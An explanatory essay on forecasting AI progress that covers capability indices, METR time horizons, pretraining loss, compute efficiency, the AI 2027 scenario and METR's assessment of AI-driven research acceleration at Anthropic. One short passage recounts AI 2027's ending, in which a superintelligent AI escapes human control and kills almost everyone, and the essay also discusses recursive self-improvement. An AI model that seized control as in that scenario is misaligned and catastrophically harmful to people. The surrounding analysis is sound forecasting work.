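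C_m is the model's ability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives an example with a slope of 1, in which a model 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88% and a model 1 unit below it scores 27%.

Suppose model A scores 27% on an old benchmark and model B scores 88%. On a harder new one, B scores 27% and model C scores 88%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is 3 units above A and C is 3 units above B. This puts C 6 units above A, although A and C have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI does this for all its data at once by searching for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores. Lewis counts about 200 models and says the typical one has scores on only a minority of the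 benchmarks.

The numbers on the scale are a convention. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130.

A forecaster who extends the line into next year assumes that one number will still describe a model's ability and that new benchmarks will measure the same thing as the old ones, but neither assumption is certain. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits ability into four parts because a single axis cannot represent benchmarks that are trivial for people but hard for models. Anthropic's own version of the index gives different results from Epoch AI's. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's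 version contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's.

### Converting points into hours

By Naam's rule of thumb, the 80% time horizon doubles with every five-point rise in ECI, so at r points a year it doubles every 5/r years. That is 4.3 months at 14 points a year and 3.7 months at 16.4.

Actual rates have been close to these. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's estimate that its best models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, gained 13.6 points a year on its own index. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 15 points a year. These rates give doubling times of four months or a little more, which match METR's.

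The match is only weak evidence for the five-point rule, because the rule comes from models that METR had already timed. The conversion gives a forecaster new information only about models too strong for METR's older tasks, and nobody has checked whether five points is still right for those models. The table starts from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 4 hours and adds 20 points.

| Points per doubling | Growth in the horizon | New 80% horizon |
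|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 times | 128 hours |
| 5 | 16 times | 64 hours |
| 6 | 10 times | 40 hours |

A small error in the rule thus changes the horizon from one working week to three. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. Across that range alone, the horizon varies by a factor of 2.6.

Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and that METR's horizon grew 40% faster after October 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's did so once, in late 2025. Because each company led the field after its own speed-up, a chart of the best model at each date can look as if the whole industry keeps accelerating.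 On this account, the industry's pace has not quadrupled, and the chart alone is not a reason to expect a third doubling.

### Pretraining loss

After pretraining, the company tests the model on text held out of the training data. The *loss* is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If three tokens had probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the average is 1.03. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI calls the same quantity log-perplexity.

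*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of the company's models on OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began OpenAI's run of mathematical results. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

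These steps are numerically small, but Pachocki associates them with fluent conversation at 0.99, useful step-by-step reasoning at 0.91, and major results in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8. He adds that it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. Even a perfect forecast of next year's loss would therefore not show what a model with that loss could do.

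*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast, after a break in February 2026. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The projected date for reaching that range depends almost entirely on which of the two rates one extrapolates.

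| Assumed pace | Fall in loss per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 to 6 months |
| Average since GPT-4 | 0.043 | 17 to 22 months |
| From 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 to 3.6 years |

The middle row matters because the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and gained two years of ordinary research progress at once. If so, the steep line mostly reflects delayed progress, and the average over the whole period is a better guide to what comes next. OpenAI's own explanation is compatible with this, since the company mainly credits long-term research and investment in computing, and automation to a smaller degree. The steep line is also based on less than a year of data.

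The measurement could exaggerate the bend, because different models may split the same text into different tokens. If a model needs 50 bits to encode a line of code, that is 2 bits per token when the line has 25 tokens and 2.5 when it has 20, although the prediction is equally good. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a worry that OpenAI did not correct for a new way of splitting text introduced with GPT-4o. If it didn't, and the new tokens are longer, the later losses are too high compared with GPT-4's, progress in 2024 looks slower than it was, and the ratio of 7.1 is too large. But this change came well before February 2026, so it can't have caused the drop after that date. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

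Microsoft has shown how companies could compare models fairly. It ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's way of splitting text, and reported a loss of 0.819, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. For companies that split text differently, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests measuring loss per byte of text.

A more serious limitation is that loss leaves out everything after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's index. The figures here come from a Chinese report on his post, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

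| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is the weaker model. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Someone forecasting from loss alone in 2023 would have predicted a standstill in the years when reasoning models appeared.

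Loss also has a floor, because some of the text is unpredictable even in principle, and nobody knows where the floor is. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.69. That is 15% of the removable error if the floor is 0.3, but 44% if it is 0.6. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor while each small gain brings a larger jump in ability. Anyone who forecasts from loss therefore assumes that the floor is still far away, that the test text stays representative, and that later stages of training keep adding about as much as they do now.

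### Computing power and efficiency

Companies can lower the loss by using more computing power for training or by using it better. In its summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Epoch AI estimates that training a model of the same ability takes about six times less computing power each year. A model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train one year would take about 10²⁵ the next.

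According to Kaplan's post, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer, and public estimates have typically been too high. Epoch AI's calculation needs a figure for each model's computing power. If outsiders overestimate recent models more than old ones, the true gain per operation is more than the sixfold that the calculation shows. The yearly rate is unaffected if they overestimate every model by the same factor. Kaplan thinks that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent growth in ability, but he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

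Other estimates of efficiency gains are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three: an older Epoch AI estimate of about 2.8 times a year, a guess of four times by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about three times based on the falling prices of open models. The article warns that their agreement is not reassuring, because they measure different things.

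Suppose the computing power of the largest training runs triples every year while efficiency grows sixfold, for a combined effect equal to an 18-fold increase in computing power. If companies then ran out of money or electricity and the runs stopped growing, the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would remain. If ability rises with the logarithm of the combined total, progress would continue at about 62% of its earlier pace (ln 6 / ln 18).

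That figure is probably too optimistic, because some improvements only help much in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If runs stop growing, researchers lose the gains that bigger runs would have brought. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, at nearly the same scale each time, and he asks them to publish the data. For now, a forecast based on computing power assumes that spending on chips will continue to grow, or that efficiency does not depend much on that growth.

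### Does the scale have equal steps?

Lewis argues that neither these measures nor METR's can show that AI ability grows exponentially, because nobody has a scale of AI ability with equal steps. On a Celsius thermometer, the change from 1° to 2° is the same amount of warming as the change from 2° to 3°. But if one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but not 50% better.

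The S-shaped curve in the ECI's formula determines how much each gain on a benchmark counts. If the benchmark has a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does going from 73% to 88%. On a straight line, the second gain would count for only about two thirds of the first. Lewis reports that a straight line, cut off at both ends, fitted the data equally well in the paper behind the index. He considers this a minor problem. Using the straight line would change the gap between two neighbouring models but leave the broad trend much the same.

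Lewis worries more that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test reasoning. The speed-up in 2024 may therefore partly reflect testers starting to give reasoning tests to reasoning models. METR's original tasks could have the same problem because they combine a set of short software tasks with a set of longer ones. He calls his evidence far from conclusive.

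Time horizons are measured in hours, a unit with a true zero, but ability still does not seem proportional to them. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twice that of Opus 4.5. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this upgrade would have added more ability than all AI research up to Opus 4.5. A logarithmic scale, on which the increase is 1.3 doublings, seems more reasonable.

Lewis argues that minutes behave like this because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child who hasn't learned the times tables takes far longer over 7 × 8 than an adult, and the adult would need weeks with textbooks to answer a question that a doctoral student answers in an afternoon. If that is how people work, a model whose ability rises by the same amount each month will have a horizon that doubles at regular intervals. The exponential growth would then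 come from how people's working times are distributed, not from any acceleration in the model's ability. The data fit this reading, since each extra 6% of METR's tasks that a model completes adds about one doubling to its horizon.

A defender of the chart could argue that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long may be twice as useful, whatever has happened to its "ability". Lewis takes this argument seriously but says the link to productivity has been loose. While time horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers went from finding a 20% loss in productivity to finding a 20% gain, with many caveats.

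Most forecasts don't need a scale with equal steps. A prediction that models will reach a horizon of 160 hours by a certain month can be checked on that date, whether the chart shows hours, logarithms of hours or the share of tasks completed. The scale matters only in deciding which line to extend, and a forecaster can test that choice by checking which line would have predicted later models. METR's logarithmic line has done fairly well on that test, though it may not continue to.

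Switching to another smooth scale also does not create or remove a sudden bend, because it multiplies the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same factor. Only a scale that itself changes abruptly at that point could create or remove one. The ECI and METR's task set may have had such abrupt changes in 2024. OpenAI's loss figures all come from the same body of code, so the bend of February 2026 is harder to attribute to the scale, even if gw is right that it was a one-off.

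Lewis's objection does undermine comparisons of the size of two advances. The paper behind the ECI found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people were less impressed by it. The paper suggests that people had got used to the improvement because so many models came out in between, or that the data on GPT-3 are too sparse. Lewis thinks there may be nothing to explain, because a different curve in the formula could have given a different ratio.

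## Forecasts of automated AI research: AI 2027 and the assessment of Anthropic

Almost all the trends described so far come from years in which people did nearly all the research behind new models. Forecasts for the next few years differ mainly over whether AI will speed up its own development. Suppose the best models can now complete half of the tasks that take people 40 hours. If that task length keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 320 hours, or eight working weeks, in a year. If AI speeds up research enough that the task length doubles every two months, it will reach 2,560 hours in a year, more than a working year.

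The far end of this process is *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says the company has not reached that point and calls the outcome "not inevitable". In a July note, METR (2026) says it studies the subject because its risk assessments depend on how capable future models will be, and it wants to know whether to expect an acceleration.

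### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. In early 2026 OpenBrain's coding agents speed up its algorithmic progress, the search for better ways to train models, by 50%. In January 2027 a new model called Agent-2 triples the pace.

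Agent-3 follows in March 2027. It is a "superhuman coder" that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, but algorithmic progress rises only to four times the normal pace because experiments still take time and each extra coder adds less than the one before. By September 2027, Agent-4 is better than people at AI research, and the company makes about a year's progress every week.

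The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and people keep control. In the other, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, AI is superintelligent (far better than people at nearly all mental work) by the end of 2027 and has killed almost everyone by 2030.

AI 2027 bases its dates largely on METR's time horizons. It extends the trend until models can finish software tasks that take people years, which is roughly what a superhuman coder would need to do. It also considers it likely that the trend will speed up, with each doubling taking about 10% less time than the one before. One reason is that longer tasks may stop requiring many new skills, since someone who can run a two-year project can probably run a four-year one.

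If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. When the first doubling takes 4 months, the next ones take 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, which adds up to 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. The total is the same whether the model starts with a horizon of one minute or one day. If each doubling were 5% shorter instead, the total would be 80 months. The forecast therefore depends much more on the assumed 10%, which nobody has measured, than on how good current models are.

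### The scenario's record

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions to check.

| Date in the scenario | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Coding agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs | About 75% by August 2025 |
| Late 2025 | The leading company has a model trained with 10²⁷ operations | Most Claude models of 2026 took under 10²⁶ |
| Late 2026 | Models finish software tasks that take people months | About 16 minutes at 80% reliability on OpenAI's own tasks, by Naam's estimate |
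| Early 2027 | AI at least doubles the leading company's pace of research | METR estimates that Anthropic's progress had doubled by October 2026, mostly because of AI |

The authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of their qualitative predictions had held up. Task length is now much further behind the scenario. A month is about 170 working hours, or some 640 times Naam's 16 minutes. On the benchmark scale that the scenario used, the models' scores imply nearly nine hours at the same reliability, about a twentieth of a month.

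The speed-up in research, however, seems to have come early. Rodriguez notes that the scenario doesn't reach the pace METR found until early 2027. AI 2027 may have overestimated the length of tasks a model must be able to complete before it helps researchers substantially, since agents that need occasional correction are already useful. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so the early speed-up may not extend to all the work AI 2027 covers.

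In December 2025 the AI 2027 team published a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. In the spring of 2026 the team brought its estimates forward by roughly a year and a half, and Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated coder moved to about mid-2028. METR's finding bears on the December revision because it suggests that AI helps a lot before it can do all the coding. According to Naam, the team's recent updates show that it still expects a singularity, meaning runaway growth in AI ability, fairly soon.

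Other forecasters were too cautious. At the start of 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gave 24 hours as her median guess for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. If that doubled every four months, it would reach 24 hours in June and 48 in October, so models probably passed her December guess by the summer. The range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, so the later estimates of 30 to 40 hours are better evidence that her guess was too low.

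### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when overall progress is, or looks set to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its progress had not sped up by a factor of 2, and it invited METR to examine the claim.

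METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training efficiency over time, headcount, computing power, spending on agents and how much code staff produced. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

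METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The assessment's main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic once estimated the old pace at 13.6 points a year, which would make the new one about 26.

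The result varies with the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower all-developer figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, so that part of the rise is the scores catching up, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

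METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause it. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Anthropic's records also show that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

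Anthropic staff using the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as double what users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported a few months before. These figures come from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system, and such self-reports can be badly wrong. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the summary of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with it. The tools have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't make people better at judging their own speed.

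Assessments of whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold changed within weeks. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a leading indicator in the private version of the August report implied a factor of 1.97, by METR's calculation. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the definition. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic stated in a later filing that it had met the definition.

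### The missing pages

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say which conclusions depended on the missing parts. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and contrasts them with the task records that OpenAI publishes. McCandlish has a point about the technical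 details, but the percentage share credited to AI seems less likely to help a competitor much.

The redactions also limit what outsiders can check with their own data. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that one can argue from the released models alone that Mythos was a single step up and the pace otherwise did not change. The evidence against that reading comes from newer models that only Anthropic and its visitors have tested. If Anthropic later releases those models, other groups could measure them and settle at least this part of the argument.

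### More AI or more of everything else

The philosopher Toby Ord defends the single-step reading. According to Rodriguez, he argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that without this jump progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, the difference between factors of 1.9 and 1.4 is about seven points, a large but possible contribution from one model. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic let it publish. That is true, but outsiders can't see the rest of the evidence, so they have no way to decide between the two views.

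The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano question the credit METR gives to AI. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, but they do not determine how much came from AI.

One such input is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, as distinct from the power that goes into training the final model. METR's confident statement concerns training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes up the research side with a formula in which

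software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labour here includes work by AI. If labour alone grew, it would have to increase about 3.5 times to double the pace (2^(1/0.55)). If the company expands its research compute in step, both need only to double. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand compute, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. Counting the extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to under half. An earlier analysis of public data had convinced him that the speed-up was real, but he disputes its cause.

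Separating AI's effect on labour from the effect of extra compute matters a great deal for a forecast, because a better model can improve the labour term by itself, whereas more research compute requires chips, electricity and money. In an account of past progress, it may be fair to give AI some of the credit for the extra compute, since a defender of METR's figure could say that the compute was worth buying only because AI had made researchers faster.

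### Where the work waits

Even a large speed-up in part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI speeds up 80 hours of a 100-hour research project tenfold, those 80 hours shrink to 8. The other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 hours, an overall speedup of about 3.6 times.

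| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 16.8× | 20× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50.3× | 100× |

If agents do 80% of the work, making them another ten times faster adds little, because the overall speedup cannot exceed 5. Raising the share to 95% lifts that ceiling to 20. The same limit appears in *AI 2027*, where 200,000 superhuman coders only quadruple the pace. Under the formula, that would happen if coding made up three quarters of the work and took no time.

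Economists expect something similar for the economy as a whole. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that "weak links", the tasks that still hold up production, limit the explosive growth that automation might otherwise cause. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey objects that such models spread innovation evenly over all tasks, although companies have strong incentives to direct it at whatever is holding them back. On this view, f rises fastest in the tasks that hold up production. The evidence from AI research is mixed. Claude's share of whole research tasks at Anthropic has grown quickly, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents wrote at OpenAI.

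The formula can also mislead when people change what they do. Anthropic's staff now produce about eight times as much code as they did in 2021–2024. If coding had been half of their job, the formula would give a gain of about 1.8 times. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models and found that, in all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. His result assumes that new code is as good as the old and no wordier, which is doubtful because METR's maintainers rejected so many AI repairs. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

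Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping. Anthropic's models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, and compute growth hasn't sped up. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms therefore have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. In the earlier example, computing power triples and efficiency grows sixfold each year, so two years of progress amount to a 324-fold gain. To reach that gain in one year while computing power only triples, algorithms have to improve 108-fold, which is about 2.6 ordinary years of sixfold gains.

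Testing algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour has to be roughly the square of the gain in algorithms. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates that labour had to increase 4 to 9 times. She then raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The staff's figure of 12 times is close, but both numbers are so rough that they could agree by chance. If research compute also grew faster, as Tadepalli believes, labour needed to rise by much less.

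### Plateau, steady growth or runaway

Progress could slow down, continue at its new pace or keep speeding up. The table illustrates each path with invented figures for a company that starts out making two years of progress, measured at the old pace, every year. The figures are running totals, in years of progress at the old pace.

| Months from now | Pace halves every six months | Pace stays doubled | Each two years of progress take half as long as the last two |
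|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 21 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

On the runaway path, the first two years of progress take 12 months, and each further two years' worth takes half as long as the last (6 months, then 3, then 1.5). Progress would become infinite at month 24, so in practice something would stop the acceleration before then. The path is identical to steady growth for the first year, so nobody could tell the two apart during that year, even with perfect measurements.

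The strongest evidence for a plateau is that several recent gains may be one-offs. When reinforcement learning used little computing power, companies could cheaply expand it tenfold, but they can't once it takes up a large part of their budget. Ord's reading of Mythos is another example. Agents also stopped producing good ideas on the NanoGPT speedrun, and OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own researchers' tasks hardly moved between March and October. However, apparent standstills have misled people before, as when pretraining loss barely fell for years while reasoning models improved rapidly. METR looked for limits on algorithms, computing power and data that would stop progress within 12 months and found none that seemed significant, though its view changed several times as it learned more.

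Companies could also slow down on purpose, a possibility that none of the trend lines includes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in September, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

The best argument for expecting steady growth is that time horizons have kept doubling for years through many changes of method. Cotra's account of research suggests why AI's help need not compound. As the easy ideas run out, each improvement takes more work, so AI has to help more every month just to maintain the faster pace. Growing revenue may also help maintain the pace by paying for more chips. Todd estimates that revenue is growing three- to fourfold a year at OpenAI and about tenfold at Anthropic. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers together also suggests that the industry has sped up much less than Anthropic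 has.

The most direct evidence of runaway acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, where the share of research that Claude does from start to finish and the gains that staff report have both risen sharply within months. METR says that the lack of clear bottlenecks creates a significant risk of even faster acceleration. Cotra calculates that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a similar projection that Todd made from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

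Some sceptics have changed their minds. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies these risks, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and, because of the assessment, thinks superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Both are reacting to the same assessment and can't inspect its main evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately. METR warns that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on verifiable tasks and to Anthropic's unusually slow start in 2023–2025. It also lists reasons it may have erred in the other direction, including signs that some growth rates have recently risen again.

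The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is "making strong progress" towards its target of building, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). That is six months later than the superhuman researcher in *AI 2027*. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, a 40-hour horizon now would grow to about 640 hours by then, or 16 working weeks, long enough for a substantial research project. If OpenAI allows for human direction, as it did with its "research intern", the target will be much easier to meet, and meeting it will be weak evidence that the system can choose which research to do.
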